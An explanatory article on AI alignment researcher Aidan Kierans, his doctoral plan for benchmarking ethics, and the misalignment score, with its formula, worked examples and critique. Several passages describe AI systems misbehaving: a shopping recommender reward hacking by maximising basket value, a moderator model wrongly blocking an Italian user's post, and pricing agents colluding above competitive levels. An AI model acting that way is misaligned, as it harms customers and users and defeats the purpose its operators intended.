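# Aidan Kierans: career and research on AI alignment

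## Career, collaborators and doctoral research plan

Aidan Kierans is a researcher in AI alignment and, as of 2025, a doctoral student in computer science and engineering at the University of Connecticut. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act on the goals or values that people intend. Kierans is best known for a formula for measuring how much goals conflict within a group of people and AI systems, and has also written on the legal liability of companies that build advanced AI. Kierans's doctoral thesis, still in progress in 2025, is about automating moral reasoning.

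Kierans's research takes a sociotechnical approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In Kierans's model, an agent is any person or AI system that can hold a goal, such as a shopper or the program that recommends groceries to that shopper. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, observe that most earlier work treats alignment as a property of a single AI system, measured against humanity as a whole. But people disagree, and an AI system can serve one person's goals by defeating another's. It might even be aligned with an adversary of the company that built it. On this view, saying whether a system is aligned requires specifying with whom and about what.

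### Career

In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Kierans recounts first earning concurrent bachelor's degrees in computer science and philosophy. Kierans also did undergraduate research in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief.

In June 2022 Kierans became a research assistant in the university's Reducing Information Ecosystem Threats (RIET) Lab, whose director, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, is also Kierans's doctoral advisor. The lab's subjects include disinformation, botnets and "weaponized controversy", and its researchers work with very large datasets from social networks. The mathematics for the misalignment score came from the study of public controversy, since people who disagree over a topic can be related in much the same way as agents with incompatible goals.

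Kierans began working on policy in the summer of 2023 as a Google Policy Fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation in Washington. Kierans helped the organisation at a Senate committee hearing on AI and human rights and built a database for tracking AI policy. The doctoral plan appeared that August, and its final part also concerns regulators.

Kierans has also worked since January 2024 as a contractor in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, a group of outside specialists who probe the company's models for dangerous behaviour. His assignments included testing an early version of Operator, a system that carries out tasks by using a computer. Kierans says the results went into OpenAI's risk assessments and the system card, which describes the model's risks. The work gave him first-hand experience of a kind of safety documentation that the later liability paper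 finds inadequate at many AI companies.

Most of Kierans's teaching dates from the same period. In February 2024 Kierans founded a student group, Beneficial and Ethical AI at UConn (BEACON), and led it until May 2025. It ran reading-group fellowships in technical AI safety and in AI policy, and grew to six organisers and four cohorts at a time. In the summer of 2024 Kierans led weekly strategy sessions for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for new alignment researchers. The sessions covered how AI might cause harm and how to choose research problems with those harms in mind. An article in *The Conversation* later presented the misalignment work to general readers.

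The latest dated evidence of Kierans's position is from 2025, when Kierans still used the description "PhD student" on the social network Bluesky (Kierans, 2025). The newest post there is from July of that year, and Kierans's personal website lists no dissertation.

### Reasons for concern about AI

The Future of Life Institute profile briefly explains why Kierans cares about existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Kierans expects AI to be the most important technology of the century, and reasons that people can misuse or mismanage any powerful technology. Kierans calls the resulting existential and catastrophic risks "non-negligible and unacceptable". This is a statement of motive more than an argument, since it gives no probability and no account of how a catastrophe would come about. The profile probably dates from about 2022,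 because it describes the first version of the misalignment project as current research.

Kierans was more concrete two years later, in an interview for The Daily Campus' *Artificial Intelligence poses novel social threats, researchers prepare for the worst* (2024). Kierans told the student newspaper that someone working alone could in theory make a bioweapon "in their garage", but that misinformation was the most likely harm. A false text still affects its readers after someone has debunked it. The two statements are compatible, because an unlikely risk can still be grave enough to deserve most of the worry. They suggest that Kierans is concerned about ordinary harms to public debate, which the RIET Lab studies, as well as extinction.

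According to the profile, Kierans also wanted to work out what it means for an AI system to hold a belief and how to ensure that the system expresses its beliefs in good faith, an interest that bears on the thesis. The goal was a set of "quantitative benchmarks for honest AI", which are standard tests researchers can use to compare systems. The doctoral plan also includes the more difficult idea of a benchmark for ethics.

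### Collaborators

Dori-Hacohen's influence is the easiest to trace. According to the University of Connecticut, she studies threats to the online information ecosystem and to healthy public discourse, using information retrieval, the science behind search engines. In 2017 she published, with Jang and Allan, a model of contention that quantifies how much of a population disagrees on a topic. Kierans and colleagues adapted this model by replacing opinions with goals and including AI systems in the population. She had also written a paper, discussed in The Daily Campus, on whether current and near-term AI could contribute to existential risk.

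Hananel Hazan of Tufts University wrote the first version of the misalignment paper with Kierans and Dori-Hacohen in 2022 and remained a coauthor of the longer version, which Avijit Ghosh also coauthored. The UConn Humanities Institute's *A Glossary for Human-Centered AI* describes Ghosh as an applied policy researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models and datasets, and as an associate researcher at Dori-Hacohen's lab. Only Kierans and Ghosh worked on both the longer misalignment paper and the liability paper.

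Kaley Rittichier and Utku Sonsayar brought the university's philosophy department into the collaboration. They and Ghosh coauthored *Catastrophic Liability* with Kierans (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes ways to document the safety of advanced AI and to establish who is responsible when it does harm. Rittichier also helped Kierans organise a workshop on machine ethics that grew out of the thesis.

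### The plan in "Benchmarked Ethics"

Kierans set out the thesis plan in *Benchmarked Ethics* (2023), a two-page paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. The National Science Foundation's record for the paper lists the foundation as sponsor. The plan starts from the opacity of neural networks, which learn by adjusting many numerical weights. An engineer who can read every weight may still be unable to say why the network produced a given output. Kierans argues that this opacity creates a risk of catastrophic failure, and proposes a route to AI systems whose safety an outsider could verify.

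Kierans plans to begin by using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose, to find constraints on the incentives that AI systems face. To illustrate, suppose two delivery robots share a narrow lane and each gets more reward for blocking the other than for giving way. A constraint might require the designers to reward giving way at least as much as blocking. Kierans does not state any such constraint formally. The paper instead describes simulations with several agents in environments that reward cooperation, competition or a mixture of the two. These simulations would test whether the misalignment score produces sensible values as the incentives change.

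Constraints of this sort can say which behaviour pays, but not which behaviour is right. For that, Kierans turns to a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as concepts joined by labelled links. A small piece of one might join "utilitarianism" to "consequentialism" with the link "is a form of". Kierans planned to build the first comprehensive graph of human beliefs about morality, in stages:

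- A program collects entries that mention "ethics", "morality" or related words from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a scholarly reference work.
- The title of each entry becomes a concept in the graph. Language-processing software looks for phrases that relate one concept to another and turns them into links, and the sections of an entry become concepts ranked beneath it.
- Once the graph is coherent, human reviewers correct and extend it. Kierans would use active learning, a method in which the software picks out the cases where a human answer would help it most.
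- The reviewers would be volunteers from philosophy departments and online philosophy communities, partly for speed and partly so that people of different backgrounds and views check the result.

The finished graph would contain moral positions and the arguments for them, and developers could train neural networks on it. Kierans contrasts this with Delphi, a prototype from the Allen Institute for AI that imitates human moral judgements. Delphi learned from crowdworkers and mostly unfiltered internet text, with no curated source in philosophy. Kierans would test the graph by training an AI system on it and comparing that system's moral judgements, and its uncertainty about them, with those of Delphi and of people in published psychology experiments.

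The encyclopedia records what professional philosophers have argued, but most participants in psychology experiments are not philosophers. A system that had learned the encyclopedia perfectly might therefore disagree with the participants, and its low score on this test would not be evidence of the graph's quality, good or bad.

The next step is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Kierans hypothesises that instrumental goals, which a system pursues as a means to something else, leave identifiable traces in a network's weights or structure. In the paper's example, a network has learned to maximise its score in a video game, and the researcher looks for the neurons and pathways whose activity correlates most strongly with collecting coins. Later work would isolate such traces and adjust them so that the network favours some goals over others. These adjustments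 would also provide evidence about what the traces represent. A neuron might be active near coins merely because it responds to round, yellow objects, but if changing it changes how strongly the system pursues coins, there is much better evidence of a coin-collecting goal.

An audit would combine the graph, which supplies moral content for training; interpretability, which connects that content to what the system does; and the misalignment score, which compares the values the system displays with those of people. Kierans expects developers to use the tools before and after release, and regulators to use them on critical systems. The plan orders the projects by how fast their fields move, so that the earliest results will not be out of date before the last ones arrive. Kierans predicts that engineers will be able to align models "quickly and without sacrificing performance", but the two-page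 plan cites no experiment that shows this.

### Can anyone benchmark ethics?

A year before Kierans's plan, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argued in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that there can be no benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. They define a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community accepts as a measure of performance on a specific task. Their objection is relevant to Kierans's plan because its title uses the word "benchmarked", but the plan does not cite their paper.

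LaCroix and Luccioni start with ordinary benchmarks, which are already unreliable. Some of the most widely used datasets have an average labelling error rate of 3.3%, and some reach 10%. Someone can correct the label on a photograph of an object by looking at it again, but moral tasks are rarely so well defined. Researchers have tried to solve this by using moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that this mistakes the purpose of the dilemmas. Philosophers devised the trolley problem to examine why an act with foreseeable bad consequences might be permissible, and it does not supply correct answers. They also argue that the practice assumes ethics is objective, which many philosophers dispute. They hold that their conclusion would stand even if they were wrong about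 the nature of ethics, because of the range of situations a system encounters in the real world.

They propose to solve this by speaking of values instead of ethics. Values always belong to somebody, so a researcher who claims to have measured them has to say whose they are.

The proposed comparison with Delphi and with experimental subjects is the part of Kierans's plan most vulnerable to this criticism. It pairs a set of human answers with a measure of agreement, so it comes close to a benchmark by LaCroix and Luccioni's definition. A high score would show only that the system agrees with those particular people. Kierans also suggests that developers could penalise "morally objectionable" outputs during training, but someone would have to decide which outputs qualify. A believer in objective ethics could answer that disagreement does not prove there is no right answer. This is a fair philosophical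 reply, but it does not much help an engineer, who still needs to know the right answers before labelling the data.

The objection applies less to other parts of the plan. A graph can record rival positions and the arguments for each without marking one as correct, so the graph itself is not a benchmark. Whether a network contains a coin-collecting goal is a question of fact, and the objection applies only when someone decides which goals to strengthen. It barely affects the misalignment score, which is always relative to a stated group of agents. This is close to what LaCroix and Luccioni recommend. An auditor could therefore use Kierans's tools to report how far a system's goals conflict with those of a named population, but the objection rules out certifying the system as ethical.

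### The plan by 2025

The misalignment score is the part of the plan that has developed most since 2023. The plan had proposed placing learning agents in environments that reward cooperation or competition, but the simulations that Kierans and colleagues published instead assign goals to agents at random or by preset. The knowledge graph was a prototype in 2025, when Kierans described it as support for "thesis research on automating moral reasoning".

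Its emphasis also seems to have shifted. In 2025 Kierans submitted a position paper titled *ReNorM: Aligning AI Requires Automating Reasoning Norms* to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Judging by the title, the target is now the standards that separate good reasoning from bad, whereas the 2023 plan referred to moral views and intuitions.

Kierans organised an online workshop on machine ethics and reasoning with Andrew Lawrence, Rittichier and Ghosh on July 18, 2025. The main activity was to be a joint session in which participants would mark up the arguments in ethics papers, according to PhilEvents' *Machine Ethics and Reasoning (MERe) Workshop*. Their annotations would be used to train software to find arguments in philosophical texts, and the organisers promised to release the resulting dataset openly. Kierans was also to give an hour-long talk surveying recent work and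 its limitations and then presenting a research agenda, according to Kierans's abstract in *Computational Approaches to Moral Reasoning*.

The 2023 design used the titles of encyclopedia entries as its basic units, but a machine can learn very little about what to do or why from a title like "consequentialism". An argument has premises and a conclusion, so a machine can in principle check whether the premises support the conclusion. This also makes the project easier to defend against LaCroix and Luccioni, because people who disagree about a moral conclusion can often still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Checking arguments this way does not settle which premises to accept, and two valid arguments can reach opposite conclusions.

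The audits depend on interpretability work to find goals inside a neural network. Apart from the plan itself, none of the publications Kierans lists deals with this yet.

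## How the misalignment score is calculated

In 2022 Kierans and colleagues used Facebook to show why it is hard to say whether an AI system is aligned. Facebook's AI may well have served the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that spread propaganda on social media, and the agency's staff could reasonably consider themselves aligned with it. The AI is largely aligned with Facebook's employees on raising the company's value, though some of those employees may find that using the site is bad for them. Americans on the right call the system misaligned because they think it subverts free speech, while Americans on the left do so because they think it amplifies disinformation. Since any single verdict would be wrong about somebody, Kierans and colleagues ask, "aligned with whom, and on what?"

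The misalignment score is the probability that two agents drawn at random from a given group have incompatible goals in a given problem area.

### From opinions to goals

The idea of drawing a random pair comes from the contention model. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) wanted to reconcile scientists' insistence that there is no controversy over climate change with the obvious disagreement among the public. They defined a topic's contention relative to a population, so a topic can be contentious among American adults and much less so among American scientists. They compared the two groups using polls.

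In this model each person holds a stance on the topic or none. Contention is the probability that two randomly chosen people hold conflicting stances, and a person with no stance conflicts with nobody. In *Modeling Controversy within Populations*, Jang, Dori-Hacohen and Allan applied the model to the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which 51.9% of voters voted to leave the European Union. The chance of drawing one Leave voter and one Remain voter is 2 × 0.519 × 0.481, or about 0.499. With two stances the highest possible value is 0.5, so they divide by 0.5 to put the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Contention among voters comes to 1.00. In Gibraltar, where nearly everyone voted to remain, it was 0.15.

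People without a stance can greatly reduce contention. About 28% of the electorate did not vote. If these people count as having no stance, random pairs that include any of them cannot conflict, and contention across the whole electorate falls to about 0.52.

Kierans and colleagues presented their adaptation of this model in a talk in February 2022, before the first paper. They replaced topics with problem areas and stances with goals, and added AI systems to the population. The arithmetic hardly changed because it depends only on which pairs conflict, not on what the members of each pair are.

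Comparing people's goals can reveal conflicts that comparing their opinions misses. In a 2024 draft, Kierans and colleagues imagine an online forum with an American user, an Italian user and a language model as moderator. The users disagree about gun control and agree about immigration, and both want to take part fully in the forum. The moderator has learned mostly from American text, so it mistakes the Italian's view of gun control, which is ordinary in Italy, for an extreme one and blocks the post. The users differ only in opinion, but the Italian is now in conflict with the moderator over whether they can post at all. This conflict belongs to a third problem area, participation in the forum. The published paper omits the example.

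In the published paper, Kierans and colleagues list four changes to the contention model: goals instead of stances, AI systems in the population, problem areas, and varying degrees of conflict and importance. Some of these are only partly new. A problem area corresponds to a topic in the earlier model, but the score now averages over several of them. Jang and colleagues had already allowed for partial conflict between stances, although their calculations used stances that conflict completely.

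Kierans and colleagues depart further from Jang and colleagues in how they treat importance. Jang and colleagues measured importance separately from contention, as the share of a population that a topic affects. They needed it to explain why Brexit was more controversial than "The Dress", a photograph of a dress whose colours divided internet users in 2015, although both topics split people almost evenly. Kierans and colleagues instead give each agent a weight for each problem area and use these weights in the calculation for every pair.

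### Versions of the paper

The first version appeared at the NeurIPS 2022 ML Safety Workshop. It gives a formula for one problem area at a time, without weights, simulations or worked case studies, and Kierans and colleagues left "more thorough verification" to future work. UConn announced in March 2023 that the paper had received the workshop's AI Risk Analysis Award. The organisers set aside $50,000 of the prize money for researchers who adequately explained how their work relates to existential risk from AI, according to their announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. If the award came from this fund, as its name suggests, it recognised the paper's discussion of risk and is not evidence that the formula works.

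The second version, for a 2023 workshop on safe and trustworthy AI, uses the same formula. Kierans and colleagues added a remark about research that links AI safety to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party acts on behalf of another whose interests differ. They saw little discussion in that research of how to measure the degree of misalignment between the two parties. They also stated that the two agents are drawn "with replacement", so the same agent can come up twice, which affects the highest possible score.

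The longest version came out as a preprint in 2024. Kierans and colleagues presented it as a poster at AAAI, a large AI conference, in February 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings that April. Ghosh joined as a coauthor. This version added weights for importance, which the 2022 talk had listed as future work, along with an average over problem areas, simulations, two case studies and appendices with derivations. The authors also changed the sampling so that the two agents must be different.

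### Building the score

The calculation starts with a group of n agents and a list of problem areas. An agent holds at most one goal in each area. An agent that has no goal in an area, for example because it is unaware of it, has the null goal.

Every pair of goals has a conflict value, c, which is the probability that the two goals are incompatible. A value of 1 means the goals are mutually exclusive, and 0 means they are fully compatible. Every goal has a conflict value of 0 with itself and with the null goal.

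In an example from Kierans and colleagues' first paper, a child wants Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to play "Baby Shark", and a parent doesn't. Suppose that Alexa's goal is to play what the child asked for. The three agents form three equally likely pairs. The child and Alexa have a conflict value of 0, and the parent has a conflict value of 1 with each of them. Two of the three pairs conflict, so the misalignment score is 2/3. The score for the child and Alexa alone is 0, which shows how much it depends on who is in the group.

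In general, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 different pairs, and the chance of drawing any particular pair is 2/(n(n − 1)). The unweighted score for a problem area is the sum of the conflict values of all pairs, multiplied by this chance:

score = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ c(i, j)

Here i and j are two different agents, c(i, j) is the conflict value of their goals, and Σ sums these values over all pairs, counting each pair once. When all goals are mutually exclusive, the sum depends only on how many agents share each goal. For example, a group of four agents and a group of three form 4 × 3 = 12 conflicting pairs.

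The weights come next. Each agent i has a weight wᵢ from 0 to 1 for the problem area, and the formula multiplies each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the two weights, which is the square root of their product:

score = 2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ c(i, j) × √(wᵢ × wⱼ)

Kierans and colleagues use the geometric mean because it finds a "middle ground" between the two agents, its square root keeps the result on the same scale as the weights, and it makes a conflict count for less when one agent cares a lot and the other cares little. Suppose the child and Alexa have weights of 1, but the parent barely minds the song and has a weight of 0.04. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.04 is 0.2, whereas the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 0.52. The household's score is 0.13 with the geometric mean and 0.35 with the arithmetic mean. The 2024 draft used the arithmetic mean in its example about a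 self-driving car.

Kierans and colleagues also say that the geometric mean is less sensitive to extreme values. This is true of unusually high values, but it is more sensitive to values near zero. If one agent's weight is 0, the pair adds nothing to the score, however much the other agent cares. They accept this because they treat an agent with zero weight as having no goal in that problem area.

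With weights, the score is no longer strictly a probability, although the paper still presents it as one. For example, if two agents each have a weight of 0.5 and their goals are certain to conflict, their score is 0.5.

The last step is to add up the scores for the problem areas and divide by the number of problem areas, m:

overall score = (score in area 1 + … + score in area m) / m

This is an arithmetic mean, which Kierans and colleagues chose so that every problem area counts equally at this stage. The agents' weights already make some areas matter more than others, so weighting the areas again would count importance twice. The researchers also wanted an increase in one area's misalignment to cancel an equal decrease in another's, on the view that each area's misalignment adds to the total.

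An agent's weights do not have to add up to 1. A person can care a great deal about both groceries and road safety, and a fixed total would force a trade-off between them. Kierans and colleagues report that when they normalised the weights, the scores depended more on the number of problem areas than on what the agents cared about.

### The shopping example

The paper's worked example has three agents: a customer, a large retailer, and the recommender system in the retailer's app. The customer uses the app to order groceries for collection, and the system saves time by suggesting familiar items and combinations for meals. Late one night, the system leads the customer to buy clearance holiday decorations they do not need. The customer feels guilty and returns them for a refund.

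For groceries, the customer wants convenience at a low price (weight 0.8) and the retailer wants to increase net profits (0.9). For household goods, the customer wants to avoid impulse buying (0.6) and the retailer wants to move inventory (0.7). In both problem areas, the recommender system's goal is to maximise the value of the basket at checkout (1.0). Kierans and colleagues chose these weights and the conflict values for illustration.

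There are three pairs, so each has a one-in-three chance of being drawn. The last column of the table is the conflict value times the geometric mean of the weights, divided by three.

| Problem area | Pair | Conflict value | Geometric mean of weights | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | Customer and retailer | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.849 | 0.028 |
| Groceries | Customer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.8 × 1.0) = 0.894 | 0.030 |
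| Groceries | Retailer and recommender | 0.1 | √(0.9 × 1.0) = 0.949 | 0.032 |
| Household goods | Customer and retailer | 0.5 | √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.648 | 0.108 |
| Household goods | Customer and recommender | 0.9 | √(0.6 × 1.0) = 0.775 | 0.232 |
| Household goods | Retailer and recommender | 0.3 | √(0.7 × 1.0) = 0.837 | 0.084 |

The contributions add up to 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods. The average of the two is 0.26, the overall score.

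The formula printed in the paper divides by n(n − 1), which is 6 here, because it counts customer-and-retailer and retailer-and-customer separately. The paper's tables of conflict values list each pair only once, so adding up the listed values and dividing by 6 would give half the correct scores.

The breakdown is more informative than the overall score. More than half of the misalignment over household goods comes from the customer and the recommender system. Scored as a pair, they have a misalignment of 0.70 for household goods and 0.09 for groceries. Kierans and colleagues use the term "strange bedfellows" for agents that are close allies in one problem area and opponents in another.

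The retailer's goals also conflict more with those of its own software over household goods (a pairwise score of 0.25) than over groceries (0.09). The system's goal counts sales at the checkout but not refunds, while the retailer pays to ship the decorations and take them back, and may lose a loyal customer. Kierans and colleagues see this as a case of reward hacking, in which a system does well on the measure it was given while defeating the purpose of that measure. They suggest that a better system would have a target that accounts for the customer's likely dissatisfaction.

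### The highest possible score

Whether 0.42 is high depends on the maximum possible score. For a given number of goals, misalignment is greatest when all goals are mutually exclusive, all weights are 1 and the agents are spread evenly among the goals. In that case, with n agents and k goals, n/k agents hold each goal.

Pick any agent. Of the n − 1 others, n/k − 1 share that agent's goal, and the remaining n − n/k hold a conflicting one. The chance that a randomly chosen partner conflicts with the agent is therefore

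(n − n/k) / (n − 1) = n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1))

The answer is the same whichever agent comes first, so it is the score. Kierans and colleagues derive the same expression in an appendix. They find that it tends to (k − 1)/k as n grows without limit, and conclude that this value is the "exclusive upper bound", which the score can approach but never reach.

That conclusion is wrong because the score approaches this limit from above. The expression equals (k − 1)/k multiplied by n/(n − 1), and n/(n − 1) is greater than 1 for any finite group. Two agents with opposed goals score 1, above the supposed bound of 0.5. Six agents split evenly among three goals form 15 pairs, of which 3 share a goal and 12 conflict, so they score 12/15, or 0.8, above the supposed bound of 0.67. With three goals, the score falls to 0.69 for 30 agents and 0.669 for 300. A small group can exceed the bound even when the split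 is unequal. The child, the parent and Alexa, with two goals between them, scored 2/3.

The mistake probably dates from the change in sampling. In the contention model and the workshop versions of the misalignment paper, the same individual can be drawn twice. Individuals never conflict with themselves in these calculations, so such draws lower the score. The maximum is then exactly (k − 1)/k, and an evenly split group of any size reaches it. Requiring two different agents removes those draws and multiplies every score by n/(n − 1). Jang and colleagues noted that the two ways of sampling give very similar results except in extremely small populations. Their populations were voters and survey respondents in the thousands or millions, but the shopping example has three agents. With the old sampling, its overall score would be 0.17 instead of 0.26.

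In the workshop versions, Kierans and colleagues made a different error by counting the null goal when they stated the range, which gives a maximum of k/(k + 1). For two goals that is 0.67, but the true maximum under the old sampling was 0.5. They also wrote that the score would be identical to entropy, a standard measure of disorder, if every agent had to hold a goal. It would instead be the Gini–Simpson index, which ecologists use to measure species diversity. Both measures are highest when the groups are equal in size, but for two equal groups, entropy is 1 bit and the index is 0.5.

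The contention model divides by the maximum, but the published misalignment score does not. A large population split evenly between two opposed goals scores about 0.5, and one split evenly among five scores about 0.8. Dividing by the maximum would give both populations a score of 1 and hide that two random members of the first agree half the time.

The error about the bound doesn't change any of the scores in the shopping example, but it does change how to interpret them. Kierans and colleagues tell readers to regard a score approaching (k − 1)/k as high misalignment. With three goals that is 0.67, and the household score of 0.42 would be nearly two-thirds of that value. But the real maximum for three agents with three goals is 1.

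## What the tests of the score show and where it falls short

Kierans and colleagues tested the misalignment score with five simulations run on a laptop. Each simulation creates an abstract "world" of agents, problem areas and goals, and computes the score as one or two settings change. The program assigns the agents' goals and weights, and the agents do not act or learn.

### The five simulations

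The first simulation varied the number of problem areas from one to five. Each area had three mutually exclusive goals, all weights were 1, and the program assigned goals at random to groups of up to 100 agents, with 100 runs for each group size. Scores varied widely in small groups and settled at one value in large ones. The number of problem areas did not affect that value, because the overall score is an average and each area has the same expected conflict.

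Kierans and colleagues suggest that misalignment in complex systems becomes more predictable as the number of agents grows, but this result comes from assigning goals at random. Two agents who each receive one of three goals at random will differ two times out of three, so the expected score is 0.67 whether the group has two agents or 100. Adding agents only reduces the variation between runs. With one problem area, the standard deviation of a single run's score falls from 0.47 for two agents to less than 0.01 for 100. Real people persuade and imitate each other, so their goals are not independent, and a larger group is not necessarily more predictable.

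The second simulation had four problem areas, with two, three, four and five goals respectively. As the groups grew, the scores approached 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, the values for a large group that splits evenly among the goals. The researchers infer that real systems with more competing objectives are likely to be more misaligned. This is true if the objectives exclude one another and have similar numbers of supporters, but the simulation assumes both conditions.

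Another simulation varied how many of 1,000 agents in one problem area held the first goal and divided the rest evenly among the other goals. Misalignment peaked when every goal had equal support and fell to zero when everyone held the first goal. The formula also implies that the size of a majority matters much more than the number of factions opposing it. If 90% of the agents share a goal, the score is 0.18 when the other 10% all hold one other goal and 0.19 when they split among four.

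The weight test changed how much one group of agents cared about its goal in one problem area, while all other weights stayed at 1. The paper's text gives the number of agents as 1,000, but the figure caption gives 100; the difference affects the scatter of the results but not their average. Kierans and colleagues report that reducing the group's weight to zero "effectively eliminates misalignment for that specific area". That is correct for two goals, because every conflicting pair of agents then includes a member of the group. With four equal groups, only three of the six conflicting pairs of groups include the one that has stopped caring, so the score for the area falls from 0.75 to 0.375. In general, with k equal groups, setting one group's weight to zero removes 2/k of the conflict.

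Because the formula takes a square root, conflict does not fall in proportion to the group's weight. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 removes half of the group's conflict with the others, and lowering it from 0.25 to 0 removes the other half. Any such change has less effect on the overall score when there are more problem areas. With four areas and two goals in each, a weight of zero in one area lowers the overall score only from 0.5 to 0.375.

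The last simulation varied the level of conflict among 120 agents with random weights between 0.25 and 0.75. Worlds with the same average conflict value had similar scores, so one problem area at 0.5 scored about the same as three areas at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The researchers call this a "holistic view of misalignment". Because it relies on an arithmetic mean, the overall score cannot distinguish moderate conflict everywhere from severe conflict in one area and harmony in the others.

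All five results can be derived from the formula by hand. They are a useful check on the code and show how the score responds to its inputs, but none of them depends on what any person wants or how any AI system behaves. For future work, Kierans and colleagues propose a harder test that applies the score to existing multi-agent simulations such as Melting Pot and Concordia. Because the agents in those simulations interact, researchers could test whether a high score predicts outcomes such as a breakdown in cooperation.

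### The car and the pedestrian

The paper's second case study uses more realistic inputs and comes from a driving challenge in CARLA, a simulator for autonomous vehicles. A pedestrian appears unexpectedly, and the vehicle has to make an emergency manoeuvre. The eight problem areas are the kinds of event that the challenge penalises. Kierans and colleagues derived the vehicle's weights from the penalties and estimated the pedestrian's weights themselves.

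They then simulated populations of 1,000 agents with different mixtures of vehicles and pedestrians. With 500 of each, about half of all random pairs contain one vehicle and one pedestrian. If their goals conflict completely in every area, the score for an area is therefore about half the geometric mean of the two weights.

| Event to avoid | Vehicle's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Geometric mean | Score |
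|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Running a red light | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Blocking the route | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Inappropriate speed | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
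| Failing to yield | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The overall score is the average of the last column, about 0.11. Kierans and colleagues notice that misalignment is low for almost every mixture of agents, which they attribute to the many problem areas with low weights. To confirm this, they set all the weights to 1, which raises the score for an even population to 0.50.

The researchers do not treat the low score as a defect, but it is a poor guide to this situation. Conflict over whether a car hits a person scores 0.35 on its own, but averaging it with seven lesser matters lowers the score to 0.11. That is close to the 0.09 for the grocery order in the shopping example, where everyone mostly gets what they want. An area that hardly anyone cares about adds almost nothing to the total but still increases the number of areas in the average, so anyone can lower the score by adding trivial areas.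 Reporting each area separately, as they did for the shopping example, avoids the problem.

The goals in this case study are also odd, because both parties have the same goal in every area, such as avoiding a collision with a pedestrian. The score would therefore be zero throughout under the model's own rules. Kierans and colleagues explain that the vehicle and the pedestrian both aim to avoid each event but may disagree about how, and they represent this disagreement with conflict values of 0.5 and 1. This is reasonable, but it means the goals in conflict are not the ones they list. Listing the conflicting manoeuvres would be clearer. For example, the pedestrian may need the car to stay in its lane while the vehicle's software aims to swerve.

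### Limits and replies

Kierans and colleagues discuss most of the model's limits. One is that an agent can hold only one goal in each problem area, although people often have conflicting goals. In their example, a person wants to eat a cookie for pleasure but also to eat less sugar. They would split "eating a cookie" into two problem areas, "consuming sugar" and "having the experience of eating a cookie", with one goal in each. They hypothesise that any inner conflict can be split this way and that combining the weighted preferences would give the person's final judgement, but they have tested neither idea.

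Splitting an area also changes the overall score. Suppose two people with weights of 1 conflict completely about cookies and agree about a second matter, so their score is 0.5. Splitting cookies into two areas, one of them sugar, lowers the score to 0.33 if they conflict only about sugar and raises it to 0.67 if they conflict about both, even though the people's views haven't changed. The researchers acknowledge that problem areas are difficult to define precisely, especially when they overlap or depend on one another.

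Under the score's rules, an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody. This fails for persuasion, because someone who wants to win converts may well be in conflict with people who would rather not have a view. Kierans and colleagues suggest allowing conflict values above 0 for the null goal in such cases, which would need no other change to the formula.

The score also describes a group at only a single moment. Researchers can repeat the calculation to build a time series, but this would record how misalignment changes, not why, and a falling score does not always mean improvement. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that alignment among AI agents cannot be static because the agents learn from one another and adapt. Drawing on social psychology, they warn of groupthink, in which members of a group adopt the values of one dominant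 individual and may act against the preferences of most members. The group's misalignment score would fall as its members adopted those values.

A harder problem is that the model does not consider hierarchy or power, which Kierans and colleagues acknowledge without offering a remedy. Every agent is equally likely to be drawn. They mention changing the sampling or scaling up part of the population, but advise against it because the model's practical value is in "aligning AI more fairly". Fairness is a good reason to count everyone equally when asking whose goals an AI system ought to serve, but it is less persuasive when the aim is to predict harm. Carichon and colleagues imagine AI agents negotiating the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake on behalf of a charity, two governments and a logistics company. If one of the governments can close its airspace, a conflict with its agent could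 stop the delivery, but the score would give that conflict no more weight than an equally intense one with the logistics company.

Carichon and colleagues also point to language-model pricing agents that learned to keep prices above competitive levels at their customers' expense. These agents might look well aligned if they were scored as a group by themselves, because the conflict appears only when the group includes the customers.

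### Who supplies the numbers

To use the score, someone has to supply the goals, the weights and the conflict values. The number of conflict values grows quickly with the number of goals, and ten goals in one problem area require 45. Surveys could reveal what people want and how much they care, but an AI system's answers to a survey may not reflect how it behaves.

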